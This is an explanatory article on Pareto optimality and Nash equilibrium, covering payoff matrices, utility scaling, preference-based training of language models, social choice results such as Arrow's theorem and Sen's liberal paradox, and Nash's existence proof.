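# Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium: definitions, relations and use in aligning several agents

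## Games, preferences and solution concepts

Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium are concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A set of choices, one per participant, is a Nash equilibrium when nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Pareto optimality is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The mathematician John Nash defined his equilibrium in a one-page article in 1950. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) credits that article with helping to revolutionise the use of game theory in economics. Researchers in artificial intelligence use both concepts because one AI system may have to serve many people who disagree, and because AI systems that act for different people have to deal with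 each other.

### A game in four cells

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of strategies. Players can be people, firms, states or programs. A game between two players with two actions each can be written as a table called a payoff matrix. The matrix below, from Garrido-Merchán (2026), *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Row picks a row and Column picks a column, each without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

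| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives an example with the same structure. Two people share a network, and each can run software that slows down when the network is congested (cooperate) or software that doesn't (defect). If both cooperate, each has an average delay of one millisecond. If both defect, each has a delay of three milliseconds. If only one defects, the defector has no delay and the cooperator has a delay of four milliseconds.

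One strategy for each player, taken together, is a strategy profile. "Row defects, Column cooperates" is a profile, and it pays 5 and 0. A strategy can be a single action, as here, or a mixed strategy, which is a choice among actions made at random with fixed probabilities. (In games with several moves, a strategy is a full plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose.) Once players randomise, the relevant number is the expected payoff: multiply the payoff in each cell by the probability of landing there, and add up. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column, independently, with probability 0.25. The four cells, read left to right and top to bottom, then have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375, so Row expects

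0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375,

and the same weights give Column 2.625.

Row could do better than 1.375. If Column cooperates a quarter of the time, Row's expected payoff is 0.75 from always cooperating and 2 from always defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response, meaning a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. Row's coin-flip gave the average of 0.75 and 2. In general, a mixture can never do better than the best action in it, so some single action is always among the best responses, and a player has no reason to randomise except among equally good actions.

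In this game, if Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One strategy strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Row and, by symmetry, for Column. The dominating strategy may also be a mixture of actions. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a player has three actions with payoffs of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) against an opponent's two moves. Neither of the first two actions beats the third against both moves, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 2 against either move, so the player should never choose the third.

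### What the numbers stand for

A payoff represents how a player ranks outcomes, all things considered. It does not measure money or selfishness. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the outcome may include a feeling such as guilt. If Row would feel terrible about defecting on a cooperator, the 5 in the matrix is wrong and the players are playing a different game.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to find dominated actions, but expected payoffs also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1944 how to measure this using gambles. An outcome's utility is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of their best outcome and 1 − p of their worst. Row's 3 for mutual cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 5,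 means that Row is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The network users rank the four cells as Row and Column do but feel differently about gambles. If delay is what they care about, their corresponding figure is 75%.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as being complete and free of cycles, then the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Money is generally not an adequate measure of this utility. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that most people would take a sure payment of nearly a million over an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble has a slightly higher average payoff.

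Utilities built this way are unique only up to scale and starting point. If u describes a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that no other utilities describe the same preferences. If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y, any outcome between them is exactly as good as some gamble on x and y. The odds of that gamble depend only on the person's preferences, so they are the same whichever valid utilities are used. Any two valid utilities must therefore be straight-line functions of each other between x and y, and the argument extends to outcomes outside that range.

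This means that when payoffs are added across people, the outcome with the largest total can depend on how each person's payoffs are scaled. In the matrix, mutual cooperation has the largest total, 6. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change what Row wants or will do, but mutual cooperation then totals 3,003, less than the 5,000 for "Row defects, Column cooperates". Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the situation to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are worth more than nine and three, but nobody can tell whether they are worth more than nine and four.

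Welfare usually means the total or average of payoffs, so measuring it requires an exchange rate between people's utilities. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Maximising a sum requires comparing utility differences, such as whether a concert ticket adds more to your life than to mine. Helping whoever is worst off, as in the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, requires comparing levels, such as whether your life is going worse than mine. The economist Lionel Robbins influentially argued that neither comparison means anything, since we have direct access to no mind but our own. Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons all the time, by estimating how other people's tastes, upbringing and circumstances shape what they get out of things, and that a judgement can be badly mistaken and still be meaningful. He concedes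 that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure others take in abstract art that one does not enjoy oneself. His reply seems right, but somebody still has to estimate and defend the exchange rate, because the payoff matrix does not include it.

### Conflict, common interest and the mixture

Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same number in every cell, so whatever one player gains the other loses. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Chess and two-player poker are also of this kind. In a common-payoff game, all players get the same payoff in every cell. For example, two drivers who meet on a road in a country without traffic rules both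 want to pick the same side, and neither cares which. Their interests don't conflict, but they can still crash because neither has a dominant strategy. Each driver's best response is to pick the side the other picks.

Most real interactions fall between pure common interest and pure conflict. Games that combine shared and opposed interests are called mixed-motive games, or often general-sum games in the literature. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer payoffs of 3 each to 1 each, but each would still rather be the lone defector. Garrido-Merchán classes every market as mixed-motive, along with every system whose agents have separate owners. He also notes that, among these types of game, "optimal" has an unambiguous meaning for the group only in common-payoff games.

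### Three jobs for a solution concept

A person deciding alone has, at least in principle, a best choice, the one with the highest expected payoff. When there are two decision-makers, the best choice for each depends on what the other chooses, so game theorists use solution concepts instead. A solution concept is a rule that picks out certain outcomes of a game as predicted, stable or desirable. These three properties are different but easy to confuse.

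Prediction is about what the players will do. A test of stability checks whether anyone would want to leave a profile if the players had arrived at it or agreed on it. Judging an outcome means assessing, from outside the game, whether it is good for the players.

Nash equilibrium is mainly used to predict behavior and to test stability. Holt and Roth describe a set of strategies as stable if nobody would want to reconsider after all players announced their strategies at once. This property makes an equilibrium a self-enforcing agreement and the only consistent advice for an adviser to all the players. With any other advice, at least one player would do better by ignoring it if the others followed theirs. Nash equilibrium is less reliable as a prediction, since people in prisoner's dilemma experiments often cooperate to some degree, contrary to the equilibrium. Holt and Roth think the concept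 is useful even there, because it shows that cooperation will be hard to maintain.

Pareto optimality is a criterion for judging outcomes. Shoham and Leyton-Brown introduce it from the standpoint of an outside observer who has no way to rank one player's interests above another's, and Nash equilibrium from the standpoint of the individual player. In the matrix, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not Pareto optimal because it gives each player a payoff of 1 when mutual cooperation would give each 3. A designer who asks for an equilibrium in this game is therefore asking for the lower payoffs.

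AI researchers also use solution concepts as training targets. Garrido-Merchán observes that a game theorist treats a solution concept as a condition that an account of rational players must satisfy, without promising that players will reach it, whereas researchers who train AI systems tend to treat it as the point their algorithm should reach. A concept can serve one of these purposes well and the other poorly.

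### Training an AI on what people prefer

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI act as people want. For language models, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the problem of using examples of what people do and prefer to train a model to consistently produce outputs that fit human values and the intended use. This is hard even with one person and one AI. With several people, there may be no single answer to what people want. With several AIs, the result for each person also depends on what the other systems do. ArtInt's *Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a software agent that shops online for its owner. The agent must represent its owner's preferences and budget, and also account for the agents of rival bidders and shops. In game-theoretic terms, the owner is the agent's principal, the person or group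 on whose behalf it acts.

A language model is a policy that, for any prompt, assigns a probability to each possible response. The standard way to train one on human judgements has four steps.

1. Developers train the model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For Llama 3, a model from Meta, this meant more than 15 trillion tokens.
2. They train it further on demonstrations, prompts paired with good answers that experts (or sometimes a stronger model) have written, so that it learns to imitate them.
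3. They collect comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Asked how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, a model might suggest a polite apology with a new date, or suggest saying you were busy and the professor can deal with it. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each response one score.
4. They let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 2 holds it back.

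The third step needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. The developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. One justification for the formula is that people perceive each response's true score plus some random error. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

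Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for utilities. The scale is not arbitrary, because doubling a difference changes the predicted choice probabilities. A large difference means that people reliably chose A over B, but not necessarily that they cared much. Someone who slightly prefers A and someone who finds B intolerable are both recorded as choosing A.

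The fourth step has a simple solution in theory. If β is the weight on the drift penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point lead in r multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by about 2.7; with β = 0.5, by about 7.4. Developers can only approximate this policy because they can't list all possible responses.

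Direct preference optimisation is a variant that skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, though it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the reasoning model R1, found that using only this check produced a model that mixed languages, and brought human preferences back for the final stages.

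When people's preferences conflict, a single score per response can fail to represent them. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, but across the group two-thirds prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because each response would have to score higher than itself. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the group splits two to one on each.

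## Pareto optimality: definition, uses and limits

Even when no single score can represent a group's preferences, an observer can still compare two outcomes if nobody in the group disagrees about which is better. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used this idea in 1881 to study barter. He considered two people trading two goods and found a curve of bargains that the pair would never both agree to change, because any further trade that helped one would hurt the other. Pareto applied the same test to whole economies. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* dates his criterion to the very end of the nineteenth century and explains it as a way to judge general welfare without comparing one person's utility with another's.

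Most welfare economists, including Edgeworth, went on adding up utilities anyway. According to Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Robbins persuaded the profession in the 1930s to reject comparisons of utility between people, and from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" used the Pareto comparison as its only basic criterion of social improvement.

### Dominance, strong and weak

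Write uᵢ(x) for person i's payoff from outcome x. Outcome x Pareto dominates outcome y if

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person i, and uⱼ(x) > uⱼ(y) for at least one person j.

Moving from y to x is then a Pareto improvement. A feasible outcome x is strongly Pareto optimal if no feasible outcome dominates it. It is weakly Pareto optimal if there is no feasible y with uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every i, so the weak version rejects an outcome only when everybody could gain at once. Suppose two people have five feasible outcomes:

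| Outcome | Payoffs | Strongly optimal? | Weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | no | yes |
| B | (4, 3) | yes | yes |
| C | (2, 5) | yes | yes |
| D | (1, 5) | no | yes |
| E | (1, 2) | no | no |

B dominates A, because the second person gains and the first loses nothing. A is still weakly optimal, since no outcome gives the first person more than 4. C dominates D in the same way. Both people would gain by moving from E to B. "Pareto optimal" without a qualifier normally means the strong version, and "efficient" is a common synonym.

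The test uses only each person's own ranking of the outcomes, so, unlike a sum of payoffs, it doesn't depend on how anyone's payoffs are scaled. Every finite list of outcomes contains at least one that is Pareto optimal. If we start at any outcome and keep moving to one that dominates the current one, each move leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. We can therefore never return to an earlier outcome, so we must eventually stop at one that no other outcome dominates.

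### Feasible compared with what

Two researchers share a computer for one night. Either can have it all night, which is worth 5 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. They can also split the night, but restarting the programs wastes so much time that the split is worth only 2 to each. The three possible payoffs, (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2), are all Pareto optimal.

Now suppose the researchers can also toss a coin for the whole night. Each expects 2.5, so the coin toss dominates the split. The list of options has grown, but the researchers and their preferences are the same.

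The coin toss has a loser, who gets 0 and may well wish they had split the night. Economists therefore distinguish optimality before the draw (ex ante), which concerns expected payoffs, from optimality after it (ex post), which concerns the result. If a lottery is optimal ex ante, every result it can produce is optimal ex post, because replacing a result that isn't optimal with one that dominates it would improve the lottery. But a lottery can be suboptimal ex ante even if all its results are optimal ex post. Suppose Ann values a car at 2 and a house at 3, while Ben values the car at 2 and the house at 9. A coin toss that gives one of them the car and the other the house always ends in a Pareto optimal allocation, and it is worth 2.5 to Ann and 5.5 to Ben. Both would do better if Ann always got the car and had a one-in-three chance of the house, with Ben getting the house otherwise, which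 would be worth 3 to Ann and 6 to Ben.

Feasibility also depends on who has what information. If sellers know which used cars are sound and buyers don't, some trades that would benefit both sides won't happen. A government that also can't tell the cars apart may be unable to improve on the market's result. When it can't, economists call that result constrained Pareto optimal. Anyone who calls an outcome inefficient therefore needs to name a better alternative and show that somebody could bring it about.

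### The frontier and weighted sums

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. An engineer comparing designs by cost and weight can discard any design if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one, and then choose among the rest. The best-known use in economics is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved. By this theorem, the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto optimal if there is a market for everything people care about, nobody can influence prices, everyone has full information and nobody's choices affect others except through prices. By a second theorem, which requires similar assumptions, a market can reach any point on the frontier if a government first redistributes wealth through the right lump-sum transfers.

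A simple way to find a point on the frontier is to give each person i a positive weight wᵢ and maximise the weighted sum W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x). The proof that this works takes two lines:

- Suppose x maximises W but some feasible y dominates x.
- Then wᵢuᵢ(y) ≥ wᵢuᵢ(x) for everyone, strictly for someone, so W(y) > W(x), which contradicts the choice of x.

The weights have to be positive, because a weight of zero guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. With weights of 1 and 0 in the table above, A and B tie at 4, so a maximiser could pick A.

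A point on the Pareto frontier does not always maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose the only possible outcomes are splitting the night between the two researchers, with utilities (2, 2), and giving the whole night to one of them, with utilities (5, 0) or (0, 5). The split is Pareto optimal. If the first researcher has weight w and the second 1 − w, the split scores 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2. Giving the whole night to one researcher scores 5w or 5(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 2.5, so no weights select the split.

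The converse does hold if the set of attainable payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If x is Pareto optimal, the payoffs that are better than x for everybody form a convex region that doesn't overlap the attainable set. A straight line (a flat surface, when there are more than two people) can separate two convex regions that don't overlap, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Some of the weights may have to be zero. For example, if the attainable payoffs fill a quarter-circle of radius 1, the end point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal but maximises a weighted sum only when the second person's weight is zero.

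Lotteries make the attainable set convex. With coins of every possible bias, the researchers can reach any point on the line from (5, 0) to (0, 5), and every point left on the frontier then maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. The split still maximises no such sum, but it is no longer on the frontier. The weights may also fail to single out one point. Equal weights here give a total of 5 at every point on the line, so a maximiser of the sum would be indifferent between tossing a fair coin and giving the night to one person.

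The weights are the exchange rate between people's utilities under another name. Proving that a positively weighted sum leads to the frontier requires no view about the right rate, but choosing the weights does. (Harsanyi later derived weighted sums themselves from a unanimity condition on gambles.)

### Unanimity as a condition on rules

Pareto optimality is a property of an outcome, given one set of preferences and one feasible set. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, also use Pareto's name for a condition on a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the weak Pareto principle as the requirement that the group's ranking place x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y. This principle is also called the unanimity condition.

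Ordinary voting rules can violate unanimity, the condition that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. Suppose three voters all rank x first, y second and z third, and the rule ranks options by their number of first places. Then y and z tie at zero, although every voter prefers y to z. Unanimity is also one of the five conditions in Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can satisfy all five when there are three or more options. The other four are that the rule accepts every possible set of individual rankings, always produces a complete and consistent group ranking, ranks each pair by people's preferences over that pair alone, and has no dictator.

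A rule that satisfies unanimity may still rank an outcome that isn't Pareto optimal above one that is. Suppose a mother has ten dollars to divide between two children who each care only about their own money. Giving one child all ten dollars is Pareto optimal, while giving each child four and losing the other two is not. A rule that ranks outcomes by how much the worse-off child gets satisfies unanimity, yet it ranks four dollars each above ten for one child and nothing for the other. Unanimity requires only that the rule rank five dollars each above four dollars each.

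The Pareto condition can arguably be dropped in special cases, such as when people agree only because their beliefs conflict, like two duellists who agree to fight because each expects to win. Dropping it altogether admits rules that nobody would want, such as a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a ranking meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

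### How much the test leaves undecided

Every division of the ten dollars that wastes nothing is Pareto optimal, even one that gives all ten to one child. Taking a dollar from that child is never a Pareto improvement. Sen finds it odd that economics settled on Pareto optimality. Adding up utilities already ignored how the total was distributed, so an obvious repair would have been to use a criterion that took distribution into account. Economists instead stopped comparing utilities between people, which removed the information that any judgement about distribution needs.

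The Pareto test also leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks (2, 2) above (1, 1) but cannot compare either with (3, 0). Treating unranked pairs as ties makes ties intransitive, because (2, 2) would tie with (3, 0), and (3, 0) with (1, 1), while (2, 2) would still rank above (1, 1). The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a rule allows intransitive ties but keeps strict preferences transitive, and meets Arrow's conditions other than the ban on dictators, it creates an oligarchy. This is a group whose members decide any question they agree on and can each block any strict ranking they oppose. Under the Pareto test with unranked pairs counted as ties, the oligarchy is the whole population, so everyone has a veto.

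Pareto optimality rules out fewer outcomes as people are added. If nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, every Pareto optimal outcome remains Pareto optimal when the group grows. Suppose there are 100 outcomes and each person ranks them at random. With one person, exactly one outcome is Pareto optimal. With two people the average is about 5, with three it is about 14, and with ten it is more than 90. With ten people, the probability that one outcome dominates another, meaning that everyone prefers it, is 1/1,024, so the chance that any of the 99 others dominates a particular outcome is below 10%. Real preferences overlap far more than random ones, which slows the growth, but two people with exactly opposite rankings are enough to make every outcome Pareto optimal. In a large and varied population, Pareto optimality may therefore be almost no reason to choose an outcome.

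Sen's remedy is to bring back rough comparisons between people. Suppose we agree only that a unit of the first person's payoff matters between half and twice as much as a unit of the second's. We can then rank (5, 5) above (7, 0), because the first person's loss of 2 counts for at most 4, while the second person gains 5. We still can't rank (5, 5) against (10, 0). Rough comparisons can shorten the list considerably without settling every comparison.

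Another weakness of Pareto optimality is that it relies on people's own preferences. In data from a 1944 survey taken in Bengal after the famine, Sen found that widows hardly ever reported being in indifferent health, while widowers complained of it a great deal. He argues that people who are badly treated for long enough can adjust to it. A Pareto comparison based on their reports will miss some of their losses.

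### Sen's liberal paradox

Those objections concern what the Pareto test fails to rule out. Amartya Sen's best-known objection is that the unanimity condition sometimes requires too much. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from cases in which majority rule looks illiberal. If you want pink walls, or prefer to sleep on your back, society should let you, however many of your neighbours disapprove. He turned this into a very weak condition and proved that it conflicts with unanimity. The theorem has four premises:

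- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must work for any preferences people might have.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, meaning that society ranks the pair as that person does, whatever others want.
- **No cycles.** Society never ranks x above y, y above z, and z above x, or goes round any longer loop.

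Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

1. Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and he prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. Society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
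2. Whether Prude reads is Prude's business, and he prefers not to. Society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By unanimity, society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

This is a cycle, so each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others. The result isn't specific to books. Let one person be decisive over a and b, and another over c and d. Suppose the first ranks the four outcomes d, a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, d, a, and everybody else also prefers d to a and b to c. The social ranking must then put a above b (the first person's right), b above c (unanimity), c above d (the second person's right) and d above a (unanimity).

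Some early critics thought Sen had misdescribed liberalism. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that there is no general presumption in favour of a person's free choice once that choice affects other people's welfare, and Prude plainly minds what Lewd reads. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that liberalism would then protect an action only when nobody objected to it. It would add nothing to the requirement of unanimity and would not address privacy or minority rights. Sen is surely right, since a right to read only what nobody minds your reading gives you hardly any protection.

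Gibbard's reply was to let people waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes these rights as alienable. In the example, Prude could insist that the book go unread rather than read it himself. But Lewd would then use his own right and read it, which Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive his right, and "Prude reads" then ranks first with no cycle. However, the rule infers the waiver from Prude's preferences about books, so it cannot account for the possibility that he values having the choice and refuses to give it up.

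A contract deals with this because Prude has to sign it. He promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, both get what they prefer, and neither loses a right against his will. But once Prude has the book, he would still rather not read it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, includes the objection that the contract is only worth something if the state will enforce it, so the law has to make value judgements after all, in this case about whether to make Prude read a novel.

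In this example, the order of moves can replace a contract. If Prude chooses first and knows that Lewd will otherwise read the book, Prude will read it voluntarily. The order of moves doesn't help in another of Gibbard's examples, about two neighbours who hate each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, Bob loves green and hates yellow, and each cares more about spoiling the other's house than about the colour of their own. Each prefers to paint their own house their favourite colour whatever the other does, but both would rather Alice's house were red and Bob's yellow than blue and green. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so moving first gives neither of them a reason to change colour.

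A more radical reply is that a right is permission to choose from certain actions, as in a game, and has nothing to do with how society ranks outcomes. The outcome is whatever the permitted actions produce. This is closer to how people ordinarily talk about rights. But the neighbours, Alice and Bob, have exactly such permissions and still end up with an outcome that both would gladly exchange for another. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) notes that the people who proposed this account never claimed it would remove the conflict, and that later work found several versions of the impossibility within it. The account also leaves open who should get which permissions. Nobody disputes that people may pick the colour of their own shirts, but society must first settle whether a smoker may smoke in a public place or a non-smoker may forbid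 it. Mapping Ignorance, a science site, describes a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict remains even when people are allowed to conceptualise the same events differently.

The remaining option is to restrict which preferences count. The paradox needs meddlesome preferences, and it cannot arise if people care only about their own reading or their own walls. It would be unrealistic to assume that nobody has meddlesome preferences, but Sen proposed that a liberal person might have them and not want all of them to count. Gotoh and colleagues describe such a person as asking society to count only those preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected affairs. If Prude is liberal in this sense, he withdraws his preference for reading the book himself over letting Lewd read it. The preferences that count then no longer unanimously favour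 "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads". Each man decides about his own reading, and the social ranking is "Lewd reads", "nobody reads", "Prude reads". The drawback is that both men, going by their full preferences, would rather have "Prude reads" than "Lewd reads".

By the time of his Nobel lecture, Sen thought that comparing how strongly people feel, his remedy elsewhere, didn't help here. Lewd's claim to choose his own reading rests on its being his reading, not on his caring about it more than Prude does, and unanimity doesn't depend on strength of feeling either. Sen concluded that each principle must sometimes give way, and that we should look for guidance in what the people concerned think about the trade-off. Lewd and Prude might both want the swap but also believe that nobody should have a say in what another adult reads, and a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't record that belief.

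## Nash equilibrium: definition, existence and limits

Alice and Bob, the spiteful neighbours, keep their blue and green houses although both would prefer red and yellow, because neither gains by repainting alone. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium. To define this exactly, write σᵢ for player i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's strategies and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if

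uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy τᵢ that i could use instead.

Since a mixture never does better than the best action in it, we only need to check switches to single actions.

An equilibrium is pure if every player uses a single action, and mixed if at least one player randomises. It is strict if every player would do worse by switching alone, as in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Strict equilibria are always pure, because a player who randomises in equilibrium does equally well with each action in the mixture.

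In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. Computer scientists usually rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so that ε is a share of the full range. On that scale, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a 0.4-approximate equilibrium, because switching to defection would gain a player 2 out of a range of 5. When ε is large, an approximate equilibrium may be very different from an exact one.

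### Solving for a mixed equilibrium

A passenger decides whether to buy a train ticket, and an inspector decides whether to check. A ticket costs 2 and the fine for dodging the fare is 8. The effort of checking lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a dodger brings a bonus of 5. The passenger's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
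| Passenger buys | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Passenger dodges | −8, 4 | 0, 0 |

No pure profile is an equilibrium. If the inspector always checks, the passenger buys a ticket. If the passenger always buys, the inspector stops checking, so the passenger starts to dodge and the inspector checks again. In equilibrium both must randomise, so each must be indifferent between their two actions. This gives one equation per player.

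- The passenger is indifferent if dodging is worth as much as buying. If the inspector checks with probability q, that means −8q = −2, so q = 1/4.
- The inspector is indifferent if checking is worth as much as not checking. If the passenger dodges with probability p, that means 4p − (1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/5.

In equilibrium, each player's payoffs determine how often the other player checks or dodges. If the railway doubles the fine to 16, the passenger still dodges one time in five, and the inspector checks one time in eight. Doubling the inspector's bonus to 10 instead cuts dodging to one time in ten.

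This is correct but rather strange, because the passenger expects −2 from buying, dodging or any mixture of the two, and so has no reason of their own to dodge exactly one time in five.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves this using a map from the set of strategy profiles to itself.

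1. For each player i and action a, compute how much i would gain by switching to a, counting losses as zero: gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)).
2. Shift probability towards the actions with gains. The new probability of a is (σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the sum of i's gains over all actions. The new probabilities are never negative and they sum to one, so the result is again a strategy profile.
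3. The map is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the profile changes the result only slightly. Expected payoffs come from multiplying and adding probabilities, replacing negative numbers by zero creates no jumps, and the denominator is never less than 1.
4. The set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to any continuous map from such a set to itself, and guarantees at least one point that the map leaves where it is. In one dimension this is easy to see: a continuous curve that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal.
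5. At a fixed point, take any player i. An average can't be lower than everything in it, so i must be using some action a that does no better than i's current payoff, and gᵢ(a) = 0. The map then divides a's probability by 1 + Gᵢ. Since that probability is positive and doesn't change, Gᵢ must be zero. No action offers i a gain, and as this holds for every player, the profile is an equilibrium.

Nash's shorter 1950 article, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used a different map, which takes each profile to the set of all best responses to it. That version requires Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued maps. Nash says David Gale suggested using it.

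The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many actions. If two players each name a number and the larger one wins, there is no equilibrium, because whoever loses or ties could have named a larger number. The proof also gives no way to find the fixed point. Suppose that in the fare game the passenger always buys and the inspector never checks. One application of the map raises the chance of dodging from 0 to 2/3. The next raises it to 0.8 and the chance of a check from 0 to 0.7. The chance of dodging then falls, and with further applications the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

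### Games of pure conflict

In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change anyone's choices, so we can treat the game as zero-sum. Suppose Row plays σ and Column plays τ in an equilibrium where Row's payoff is v. Column can't get more than −v against σ, so σ gives Row at least v whatever Column plays.

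- Column can't gain by switching, and Column's gains are Row's losses. So σ gives Row at least v whatever Column does.
- Row can't gain by switching. So τ holds Row to at most v whatever Row does.

Row therefore has no strategy that guarantees more than v, so σ is a maximin strategy, one with the best possible worst case. By the same reasoning, τ is a maximin strategy for Column. The number v, called the value of the game, is the same in every equilibrium because it is the most that Row can guarantee.

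Players can therefore combine strategies from different equilibria. If σ′ and τ′ form another equilibrium, then σ still guarantees Row at least v and τ′ still holds Row to at most v, so Row gets exactly v when the players use σ and τ′, and neither player can do better by switching strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that such a value exists, is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in these games, as Nash noted in 1950.

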